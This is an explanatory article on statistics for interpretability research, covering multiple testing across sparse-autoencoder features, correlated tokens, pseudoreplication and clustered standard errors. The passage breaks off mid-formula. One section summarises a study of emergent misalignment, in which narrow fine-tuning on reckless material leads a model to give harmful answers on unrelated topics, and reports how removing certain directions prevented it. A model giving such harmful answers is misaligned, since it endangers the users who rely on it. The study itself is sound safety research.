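# Statistical inference for interpretability experiments with correlated tokens and thousands of features

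## What interpretability experiments measure and how they produce false findings

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it is mechanistic interpretability, the search for the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the aim as reverse engineering a network's learned parameters into algorithms that a person can read. Researchers experiment by running text through a model, recording numbers from inside it and looking for regularities. A typical finding is that one internal feature is active on positive film reviews but not on negative ones, or that removing the feature changes the model's predictions.

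It is difficult to test statistically whether such a finding arose by chance, because each document supplies hundreds of correlated measurements and a single experiment tests thousands of features. An analysis that ignores either the correlation or the number of tests will report features that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

### From text to features

A language model processes text that has been split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Some of these additions come from attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the total into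 a score for every possible next token.

A token's activations at a given layer are the numbers the model computes for that token there. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Each token has 768 activations at the layer they chose, so a 100-token article yields 76,800. All of these come from one article with one topic, and attention has mixed information among its tokens in the layers up to that one.

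Single activations seldom stand for anything a person can name, because a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write a token's activations **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

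Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature (or, in many papers, a latent). The number fᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation on this token, **b** is a constant, and **ε**(**x**) is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in Kerrigan and colleagues' SAEs. Training penalises reconstruction error and total feature activity, so most of the fᵢ are zero. Kerrigan and colleagues imposed sparsity directly by allowing only 8 of their 6,144 features to be active on any one token. People name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, and one of Kerrigan and colleagues' features, for example, responds to sports statistics.

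Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, examined a larger SAE with 32,768 features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small public language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar gives the SAE's expansion factor as 8, but Pythia-70M has 512 activations per token at each layer, so 32,768 features is an expansion factor of 64, the same ratio Marks and colleagues used for this model.

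### Probes, ablations and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from the activations at one layer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. A successful probe shows that the layer holds the information, but not that the model uses it.

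To learn about use, researchers intervene. In an ablation they remove a feature's contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by substituting an average, and record how the output changes. Marks and colleagues call the change an indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

Here m is a measure of the output on input x, and do(a = 0) means running the model with component a forced to zero. For the input "The teacher", m can be the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". A component with a large effect on m affects the model's choice between the two verbs.

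A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, researchers claim, produces a behaviour. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where C is the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 components, counting from layer 2 upward, accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement.

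A feature's association with a behavior is weak evidence about what ablating the feature will do, even when the statistical analysis is flawless. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that their association-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but their aggregate results support the same conclusion. Across four pairs of model and SAE, features chosen by estimated effect had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient.

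### The feature screen

Most searches still start with association, because ablating tens of thousands of features one at a time takes a lot of compute. In a feature screen, researchers collect labeled texts, such as film-review sentences marked positive or negative. They run every text through the model and the SAE, record each feature's activations, and score each feature by how strongly its activations are associated with the label. Then they rank the features by score and report the highest-ranked ones.

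Studies score features in different ways. Kantamneni and colleagues take the absolute difference between a feature's mean activation on texts with the label and its mean on texts without it. Kerrigan and colleagues collect the articles in which a feature is active on at least one token, then compute the percentage that the model labels *Sports* or the percentage it misclassifies. Guo and colleagues note that correlations and separate significance tests for each feature are also common.

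For a sentiment screen, Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences, and tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features.

### Testing one feature

In an example with invented numbers, half of the 4,096 sentences are positive, and one of those features has a mean activation 0.06 higher on the positive half. The researcher wants to know the difference over all sentences of this kind, of which these 4,096 are a sample. Statisticians call that target quantity the estimand.

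Another sample would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how different: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and for a difference between two independent means it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the activations have a standard deviation of 0.64, each mean has a standard error of about 0.014 and the difference has one of 0.02.

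*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, gives the usual 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 0.02 to 0.10. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true difference.

The null hypothesis here is that the feature's mean activation is the same on positive and negative sentences. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an estimated difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. An estimate three standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.003. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05 and call the result significant. A single test with this threshold rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty, but a significant result does not mean that the null hypothesis has a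 5 per cent chance of being true.

### Testing 32,768 features

Now run the test on every feature in the SAE, and suppose that none of them has anything to do with sentiment. The expected number of rejections is

$$32{,}768 \times 0.05 \approx 1{,}638$$

and every one of them is false. This average holds even if the features are correlated with one another, though correlation makes the count swing more from sample to sample. With independent features it would usually land within 80 of 1,638.

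Reporting only the top-ranked features does not prevent false findings, because the null features with the largest chance associations also rank near the top. Among 32,768 independent true nulls, the smallest p-value averages about 0.00003, which corresponds to an estimate more than four standard errors from zero. With 4,096 sentences, a correlation of only about 0.065 with the label is enough to produce that estimate, but the feature would look like a discovery to anyone who saw it alone.

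Some features of a real SAE presumably do track sentiment. Suppose 500 do and the test catches every one. The other 32,268 contribute about 1,613 false positives, so about three-quarters of the list is wrong. Enkhbayar likewise warns that, for an SAE of about this size, most of the apparent discoveries may be false without a correction for the number of tests.

### Copying the data

The figure of 1,638 assumes that each p-value is correct, which requires a correct standard error. The formula s/√n is correct only for independent observations.

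If an analyst copies every row of the data ten times, the mean does not change, the standard deviation hardly changes, and the data contain no new information about sentiment. But n in the formula becomes 10n, so the naive standard error shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. An estimate that was one standard error from zero, with a p-value of 0.32, now appears to be 3.16 standard errors away, with a p-value of 0.002.

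If all 32,768 null hypotheses in the screen are true, the share of features that pass the 0.05 threshold rises from 5 per cent to about 54 per cent, and the expected number of false positives rises from 1,638 to roughly 17,500.

If an analyst screening features treats each token of a film review as a separate observation and gives it the review's label, the tokens are partial copies of one another. They share an author, a film and a verdict, and attention has spread information among them. Miller points out that a group of perfectly correlated observations counts as a single observation. Tokens from one document usually fall somewhere between perfect correlation and independence.

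### The dead salmon

Brain imaging researchers faced the problem of many tests earlier. In functional MRI, a scanner measures a signal related to blood oxygen every few seconds in small blocks of the head called voxels. Researchers then test every voxel for a change between task and rest. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what emotion each person was experiencing. They tested 8,064 voxels at an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, and 16 were significant, including several in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

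About eight of 8,064 voxels would pass that threshold by chance, so sixteen is not very surprising. The researchers had also smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels cross the threshold together. They then repeated the comparison twice, controlling first the familywise error rate (the probability of at least one false rejection among all tests) and then the false discovery rate (the expected share of false rejections among all rejections). No voxel remained in either analysis, even when they relaxed the permitted rate to 0.25.

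The omission was common at the time. In the journal version of the study, under the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* for 2008 and found a correction in only 193. They also listed problems that a correction does not fix. Successive scans of one head resemble each other, much as neighbouring tokens do, and the salmon analysis did not account for this. Selection is another problem. Researchers who pick voxels for their high correlation with a task, and then report that correlation from the same data, will overstate it. The same happens when a feature screen ranks features and reports their scores from the same texts.

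### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) transfers the experiment to language models, replacing the fish with BERT, a widely used text model. The model was untrained and had random weights, so it could not contain any learned mechanism for sentiment. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, which left one observation per sentence and avoided treating tokens as independent. At each layer, they correlated the sentiment label with each principal component, a direction along which the activations vary most. Some combinations of layer and component reached p < 0.05, which requires a correlation of only about 0.11 with 300 sentences. They also trained a simple probe on the layers' activations, and it predicted sentiment with some accuracy on held-out sentences.

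The correlations are false positives of the same kind as the salmon's voxels. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to survive one. They describe the demonstration as an easy case that a correction removes, but a correction only addresses chance findings, and the probe's accuracy may not depend on chance. Random layers transform the words of a review but can preserve the differences between them. "Awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Its accuracy may therefore be real even though the conclusion that the network has learned to represent sentiment is false. Detecting that error requires comparing the trained network with randomised ones.

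Correcting for multiple tests does not fix the errors caused by copied data. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For the same 32,768 true nulls, this keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5 per cent on the original data. When every row is copied ten times, about 4,200 features still pass, because the correction assumes the p-values are correct and copying the rows makes them wrong.

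## Deciding which observations are independent

Before computing the standard error s/√n, an analyst has to decide what counts as one independent observation (the unit of analysis). Fifty film reviews of 200 tokens each give 10,000 activations for every feature. Depending on what the study claims, n may be 10,000, 50 or 1.

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of an ecologist who wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates under 1 metre and 10 metres of lake water. The ecologist sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, but a significant result is evidence only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. To support a claim about depth, the ecologist has to place bags at several locations at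 each depth. The independent unit is then the location, and the bags only measure what happens there.

Pseudoreplication is Hurlbert's name for testing a hypothesis with a measure of random variation that does not fit that hypothesis. This error appeared in 27 per cent of 176 experimental ecology studies published from 1960 onward, and in 48 per cent of those that used inferential statistics.

Comparing 5,000 tokens from one positive review with 5,000 from one negative review can show that a feature behaves differently in those two reviews. For a claim about positive and negative reviews in general, each review counts as one observation, so the sample size is one per group.

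Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, distinguishes simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication. The two-review study is simple pseudoreplication because it has one unit per condition and many measurements of each unit. In temporal pseudoreplication, the repeated measurements follow one another in time, much as tokens follow one another in a text. In sacrificial pseudoreplication, a researcher has real replicates, say 50 reviews per condition, but pools all their tokens. This form is the easiest to repair, because the analyst only has to average within each review.

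### Claims and their units

Interpretability papers make claims at several levels, and a different repeat of the study corresponds to each.

| What the claim covers | Unit | What a repeat would redraw | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tokens in the same documents | Token, or a stretch of neighbouring tokens | Token positions | Documents, SAE, model |
| Other sentences in the same documents | Sentence | Sentences, with their tokens | Documents, SAE, model |
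| New documents from the same source | Document | Documents, with all their tokens | Source, SAE, model |
| New wordings of a task | Prompt family: all prompts built from one template | Templates, with all their prompts | Task, SAE, model |
| New datasets or tasks | Dataset | Datasets, with all their texts | SAE, model |
| Retrained SAEs | SAE training seed | The SAE and every later step of the analysis | Training recipe, model |
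| Other language models | Model | The model and the SAEs trained on it | Method |

None of these rows applies to a claim about one fixed set of prompts. Suppose a researcher reports that ablating a feature lowers a score on 200 particular prompts. If the model's computation is deterministic, the measured change is the quantity of interest itself and has no sampling error. If the model generates its answers by random sampling, the researcher can draw more answers to each prompt, and the standard error reflects only the random variation between those answers.

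Most feature screens are used to draw conclusions about new documents, so the document is the usual independent unit. But documents can be copies of one another. If a news corpus contains the same agency story from six newspapers, the story is a better unit than the article.

Researchers often generate prompts by filling slots in a sentence template. A thousand prompts built from four templates give only four observations for a claim about how the model handles new wordings. How much wording matters depends on the quantity being measured. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment with 100 templates for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Within a subject, the best and worst templates were about 10 per cent apart on average, but the ranking of models averaged over subjects hardly changed. One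 template could therefore be enough to support a claim about which model scores higher, but not a claim about the score itself.

Whether a researcher needs to retrain an SAE depends on whether the claim is about that SAE or the method used to train it. "This feature is more active on positive reviews" is about a feature in a particular SAE, so it can be tested without retraining. "The model represents sentiment in a direction that SAEs recover" also applies to SAEs that nobody has trained yet. To test it, the researcher has to retrain the SAE with different random seeds and record one result per seed. Because training starts from random numbers, the same feature will not appear at the same index in each run, so the researcher also has to repeat the screen and the selection of the top feature each time. In the tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026)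 recommends at least 10 seeds for experiments with random components and considers 30 comfortable.

When a study makes a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation. Didenko and colleagues say that anyone ranking models must treat each model as a cluster, a group of observations that may depend on one another. Models from one developer may share training data, so there may be fewer independent observations than models.

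Taking more measurements within each independent unit adds little support for a claim about units in general. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a computer network once, records the delays of a million packets and sets n to a million, although the student has only one experimental unit, observed a million times. The tutorial's default remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number, such as its mean delay, and compute the statistics from those numbers. In a screen of features on film reviews, each review would contribute one mean activation per feature.

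### How tokens reveal their source

Tokens from the same response can be so similar that a simple classifier can identify which response they came from. In one demonstration, an interpretability researcher recorded the layer 10 residual stream for every token as R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answered 50 MMLU questions. This gave over 10,000 vectors. A logistic regression trained to predict which response each vector came from was over 90 per cent accurate, against about 2 per cent for guessing. The researcher thought accuracy this high might be a mistake, but a random forest, a different kind of classifier, still reached 65 per cent.

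The researcher measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Each response had about 200 tokens, so a typical test token had about 160 others from its own response in the training data, often including its immediate neighbours.

This is harmless when the task is to identify the response, but it ruins most other experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model has some internal sense, midway through a response, that its final answer will be wrong. The researcher might label every token by whether its response ended correctly and train a probe on the tokens. If the tokens are split at random between training and test sets, the probe can succeed without detecting any such sense, by learning what is peculiar to each response and associating it with that response's label.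 If half of the 50 responses are correct, a probe that identifies the response for 90 per cent of test tokens and guesses the label for the rest will score about 95 per cent.

Grouped cross-validation prevents this leak by keeping all the tokens of a response in the same fold, so the probe is tested only on responses that were not in its training data. The right grouping again depends on the claim. If the model answered each question several times, all the answers to a question belong in the same fold. A claim about unfamiliar subjects requires holding out whole subjects.

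Grouping corrects the evaluation but doesn't change the training. The probe may still use its capacity to fit quirks of the training responses, and adding more tokens from those responses can even make this worse. The researcher behind the demonstration had this problem in another project and kept only one data point per response. Grouping also doesn't increase the number of responses. If a probe's predictions mostly agree within a response, an accuracy near 50 per cent on 50 responses has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, however many tokens the responses contain.

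### Correlating within each response

The same researcher and colleagues ran into a less obvious form of the problem when they wanted to know whether two measures agreed on how strongly each sentence in a model's step-by-step reasoning influenced each later one. One measure used changes in the model's token scores, and the other estimated the influence from the readable text. They had 20 responses, with one matrix per measure for each response. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements, so they could have pooled more than 100,000 pairs of numbers, computed a single correlation and obtained a tiny p-value.

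Pooling elements across responses can make weak evidence look decisive. Suppose the two matrices are positively correlated in 11 responses and negatively correlated in the other 9. Chance could easily have reversed that count, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 9 about 82 per cent of the time. But if each response has 10,000 elements, a pooled analysis treats the data as 110,000 points in favour of a positive correlation and 90,000 against. Pooling can also produce a correlation where no response contains one. If some responses have higher values in both matrices, the pooled values will be correlated even though the values within each response are not.

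The researchers instead computed one correlation per response, then reported the average and the number that were positive, which was 18 of 20. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about four times in 10,000, so the evidence is strong even with only 20 observations. The method gives short and long responses equal weight, which suits a claim about responses but would be wrong for a claim about pairs of sentences.

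### Words as a sample

Psychologists have argued over a similar problem for fifty years. In a typical language experiment, every participant reads the same list of words, and the researcher tests whether the difference between two kinds of word is consistent across participants. This test supports a claim about new participants reading the same words. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark objected that psychologists were drawing conclusions about language in general. To support those conclusions, the analysis has to treat the words as a sample too and account for how the result might change with different words.

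The usual remedy starts with two tests. The statistic F₁ measures the effect against its variation across participants, after averaging over words, and F₂ measures it against its variation across words, after averaging over participants. Clark's proposal combines them:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

With about 30 participants and 30 words, F₁ = 6 and F₂ = 5 are each significant at the 0.05 level, but the combined test, min F′, is only 2.7, which is not significant. Passing both tests separately is not enough because each ignores one of the two sources of random variation, participants or words. In a real case from Schuurman (2011), an effect was significant by participants and marginal by words, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.195. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that F₁ or F₂ alone could produce false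 positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases, and that the combined test is very conservative when the words vary little.

An interpretability study has the same structure when it runs several retrained SAEs on the same documents. With S seeds and D documents, the variance of the average result is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as S × D grows. Here σ_S is the standard deviation of the result across seeds and σ_D is the standard deviation across documents. Take invented values of 0.03 and 0.6, with 3,600 documents. A study with one SAE will report a standard error of 0.01, which is right for that SAE. For SAEs of this type in general the standard error is about 0.032, and no number of extra documents will bring it below 0.03. Nine seeds would bring it to 0.014.

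Clark's critics reply that experimenters rarely draw words at random. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, say that Clark's critique profoundly affected the field but think that researchers misunderstand it. As Schuurman summarises their position, experimenters often match the words in the two conditions for properties such as length and frequency, or counterbalance them so that every word appears in both conditions. Differences between words then largely cancel, and the test across participants is enough.

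Running the same prompt with and without an ablation removes the differences between prompts that exist before the ablation, which makes the estimate much more precise. But the ablation may have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another, and pairing does not remove that variation, so a claim about new prompts still requires treating the prompt as the unit of analysis.

### When clustering is unnecessary

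A clustered standard error allows any dependence within clusters and assumes independence between them. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how the researcher drew the sample and how units came to have the treatment. They reject the cautious rule of clustering whenever observations within a group resemble one another, and using the largest groups available. Resemblance cannot be the criterion, they argue, because people resemble one another within states, age groups and sexes, and economists do not cluster by all of these.

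Whether observations can be treated as independent depends first on how they were sampled. If a researcher picks individuals at random from a population, the ordinary standard error of their mean is correct, even if neighbours are alike. The same is true of 10,000 tokens drawn one at a time from a corpus of billions, nearly all from different documents. If a screen samples documents and keeps every token, the ordinary standard error may be wrong, because repeating the screen would sample whole documents rather than individual tokens.

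The second consideration is whether everyone or everything in a cluster shares the same treatment. Abadie and colleagues regressed the logarithm of earnings for 2.6 million people in the 2000 US census on an indicator of whether at least 55 per cent of people in the person's state had attended some college, which is the same for everyone in a state. The estimate was 0.1022, which is 85 standard errors from zero using the ordinary standard error of 0.0012, but 3.3 using the clustered one of 0.0312. All the tokens in a review likewise share its sentiment label, so the ordinary standard error would also be too small.

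They then used each person's own college attendance, which varies within states. The ordinary standard error was again 0.0012 and the clustered one was 0.0269, but their method gave 0.0035. The conventional clustered formula assumes that the data include only a few states from a much larger population of states. Since the census sample covers all of them, the formula overstates the uncertainty almost eightfold.

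An earlier version, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), distinguishes the two targets with a simulation. The population has 100 clusters, and a treatment has an effect of +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The ordinary 95% interval contained zero in 95.0% of 10,000 random samples that included all the clusters. The clustered interval was so wide that it almost always contained zero. Yet Abadie and colleagues call both standard errors correct, "but for different estimands".

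Suppose the clusters are 100 documents and the effect is a feature's extra activation on digits. With about 1,000 tokens per document and the simulation's other values, the standard error is about 0.008 for the average effect in those documents and about 0.1 for the average effect in the corpus they came from. Researchers can't tell from the tokens which standard error is appropriate, because a sample contains no information about whether there are documents outside it. Reporting the larger one therefore doesn't replace stating which average is being estimated.

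In an ordinary feature screen, the document is the independent unit under both Hurlbert's argument and Abadie and colleagues', because the researcher samples documents, each document has one label, and the claim concerns new documents. The cautious rule of clustering whenever members of a group resemble one another goes wrong when the study already includes every group of interest. For example, Kerrigan and colleagues' classifier sorts news into four topics. Articles on the same topic resemble one another, but a claim about that classifier does not extend to a fifth topic, so clustering by topic would needlessly reduce the sample to four observations.

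The quarrel over matched words comes down to one term in Abadie and colleagues' variance formula. When treatment is random within clusters, leaving some clusters out of the sample adds an amount proportional to

$$(1-q)\sum_m n_m^2\,(\tau_m - \tau)^2$$

where q is the fraction of the population's clusters that the study samples, n_m is the size of cluster m, τ_m is the average effect in it and τ is the average effect overall. The term is zero if the study includes every cluster or if the effect is the same in all of them. Raaijmakers and colleagues' advice is safe under either condition. For ablations, a constant effect across prompts is an assumption that a researcher can check by looking at the effects prompt by prompt.

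### A study that declares its clusters

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) states its unit of analysis before giving any results. It studies emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad material, such as reckless medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout the further training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

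The model answered each prompt many times, and Nadaf uses the prompt cluster as the unit of analysis because answers to the same prompt are correlated. The 27.7 per cent comes from 2,100 answers in 83 clusters, with a 95% interval of 21.3 to 34.6. If the answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8 to 29.6, less than a third as wide, but a fall to zero is convincing with either interval.

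Smaller effects are more sensitive to the choice of unit. In another experiment, Nadaf froze certain weights during training and measured the change in the model's preference for misaligned answers. The change was −0.541 (p = 0.033) across individual test rows and −0.647 (p = 0.052) across prompt clusters. The estimates differ because the first average counts every row equally and the second counts every cluster equally. The two p-values provide similar evidence, but a researcher who reported only the row-level result could have called it significant. The wrong unit can also falsely suggest that there is no effect. In a third test, the row-level interval lay inside a band that Nadaf had fixed in advance as practically zero, but the cluster-level interval did not, so Nadaf claims only that the test failed to detect a difference.

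Pairing helps here too. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The two readings had a correlation of 0.99 across 75 prompt clusters, so subtracting one from the other within each cluster clearly showed a difference of only about 7 per cent of the baseline.

These intervals account only for variation across prompts. As a control, Nadaf removed a random set of directions of the same size, and misalignment stayed at 27.5 per cent. That control used a single random draw, so its interval describes how those particular directions would behave on new prompts. A claim about random directions in general would need many draws, each treated as one observation. Generalizing to language models as a whole would also require testing more models than the one Nadaf used.

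## Standard errors when tokens come in documents

An analyst who treats the document as the independent unit can either average each feature over a document's tokens or keep the individual tokens and correct the standard error. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the feature's values are correlated within a document.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. Here it is the correlation between a feature's activations on two tokens of one document. Take G documents of m tokens each, so n = Gm tokens in all, and suppose that activations have variance σ² and that different documents are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. Each document contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the mean over all tokens has variance

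$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{G\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]}{(Gm)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction σ²/n is the variance of the mean when tokens are independent. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would yield an equally precise mean.

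Suppose a screen uses 200 documents, half of them positive, with 500 tokens each, and a feature has ρ = 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the 100,000 tokens give about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. The correct standard error is √10.98 ≈ 3.3 times the naive one. A difference between positive and negative documents that seemed to be 5 standard errors from zero is about 1.5, and its p-value rises from less than one in a million to 0.13.

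A correlation of 0.02 matters because each token shares its document with 499 others, even though it would look negligible in a scatter plot. Even ρ = 0.002 would double the variance. If all 32,768 features of an SAE had ρ = 0.02 and none was related to the label, about 55 per cent of them would pass the naive test at 0.05, slightly more than if the analyst had included every row of independent data ten times.

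Doubling the number of documents doubles the effective sample size, but doubling their length to 1,000 tokens only raises it from 9,100 to 9,500. No length can raise it above G/ρ = 10,000.

These figures for longer documents assume that ρ stays the same as m grows, which requires distant tokens to be as correlated as neighbouring ones. When correlation fades with distance, ρ is the average over all pairs of tokens in the document, and (m − 1)ρ is the sum of a typical token's correlations with all the others. If each token had a correlation of 0.3 with the ten tokens on each side and none with the rest, the design effect would be about 7 at any length well above 20 tokens. Extra tokens would then be nearly as useful in longer documents as in new ones.

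### Computing it from data

An analyst does not need to know ρ. Miller gives a clustered standard error for a mean that uses the observed products directly:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d=1}^{G}\;\sum_{t\neq u}(y_{dt}-\bar y)(y_{du}-\bar y)$$

Miller wrote the formula for scores on groups of related test questions. In a feature screen, y_dt is the activation on token t of document d, and SE is the naive standard error. The sum runs over all pairs of different tokens within a document. This sum is large when activations in the same document tend to be above or below the overall mean together, and near zero when they are unrelated.

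To calculate the clustered standard error of the mean, we add up the deviations from the overall mean within each document, square each document's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n, the number of tokens. Suppose one document has activations 1 and 1 and another has 3 and 3. The mean is 2 and the totals are −2 and +2, so the clustered standard error is √8/4 ≈ 0.71. Treating the four tokens as independent gives √4/4 = 0.5.

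Many analyses need a regression, for example to compare positive and negative reviews while adjusting for a token's position in the text. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), gives the general version, called the sandwich estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta) = (X^\top X)^{-1}\left(\sum_{g=1}^{G} X_g^\top \hat u_g \hat u_g^\top X_g\right)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

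X holds the predictors, with one row per token. X_g holds the rows for document g, and û_g holds that document's residuals (observed minus fitted activations). As in the recipe above, the middle of the sandwich multiplies each residual by its predictors, adds the products within each document and squares the totals. With a constant as the only predictor, the formula reduces to Miller's. The sandwich formula allows any pattern of dependence within documents and any differences in variance, but assumes that documents are independent. The same construction works for logistic regression, with the second derivatives of the log-likelihood in place of XᵀX.

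### Labels that vary within a document

The full design effect applies when a label is the same for every token in a document, such as a review's sentiment. Many interpretability questions instead concern properties of individual tokens, such as whether a feature responds to digits.

The products of predictor and residual, which statisticians call scores, determine the penalty. MacKinnon and colleagues give the design effect of a regression coefficient as 1 + (m − 1)ρ_s, where ρ_s is the intraclass correlation of the scores. Suppose the predictor x and the residual e are independent of each other and both have mean zero. For two tokens i and j of one document,

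$$\mathrm{E}[x_i e_i\, x_j e_j] = \mathrm{E}[x_i x_j]\,\mathrm{E}[e_i e_j] = \rho_x\sigma_x^2\,\rho_e\sigma_e^2$$

Dividing by the variance of a score, σ_x²σ_e², gives ρ_s = ρ_xρ_e, so the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e$$

A label fixed for the whole document has ρ_x = 1, so it has the full design effect of 10.98. Digits are somewhat more common in some documents than in others, so an indicator for digits might have ρ_x = 0.05. With the same 200 documents, its design effect would be 1 + 499 × 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 1.5, and a naive z of 5 would fall only to about 4.1.

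The design effect can be less than 1, for example when exactly half the tokens in every document have the property. The deviations of x then sum to zero within each document, so their average correlation is −1/(m − 1) and the design effect is 1 − ρ_e. Anything that shifts all of a document's activations affects both halves equally and cancels out of the difference between them. With ρ_e = 0.02 the variance is only 2 per cent below the naive figure, but with ρ_e = 0.5 it would be half that figure.

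This gain depends on the contrast being about equal in every document. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 and the true difference between the two halves varies across documents with a standard deviation of 0.1, the naive variance of the estimated difference is 4/100,000 = 0.00004. Variation between documents adds 0.1²/200 = 0.00005, which more than doubles it. The clustered formula accounts for this variation automatically, so it is worth using for within-document contrasts too. The extra term is unnecessary only when the claim is restricted to those 200 documents.

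Analysts sometimes try to remove the dependence between tokens by subtracting each document's mean, which economists call including cluster fixed effects. MacKinnon and colleagues show that this removes all the dependence only if the document's shared influence is the same on every token. For example, a sarcastic tone may change a feature's activation on adjectives but not on articles, and subtracting the mean leaves part of that pattern in the data. They recommend clustered standard errors even with fixed effects. Fixed effects can't be used for a label that is constant within documents, because subtracting the mean makes the label zero for every token.

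An ablation run on the same text is also a within-document contrast. The analyst records the change in the model's loss at each token and uses these changes in Miller's formula in place of the activations.

### Documents of unequal length

Real documents vary in length, and the average length is the wrong m for the design effect. The number of pairs in a document grows with the square of its length, so long documents contribute most of the covariance. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses the size-biased mean,

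$$\tilde m = \frac{\sum_d m_d^2}{\sum_d m_d} = \bar m\,(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2)$$

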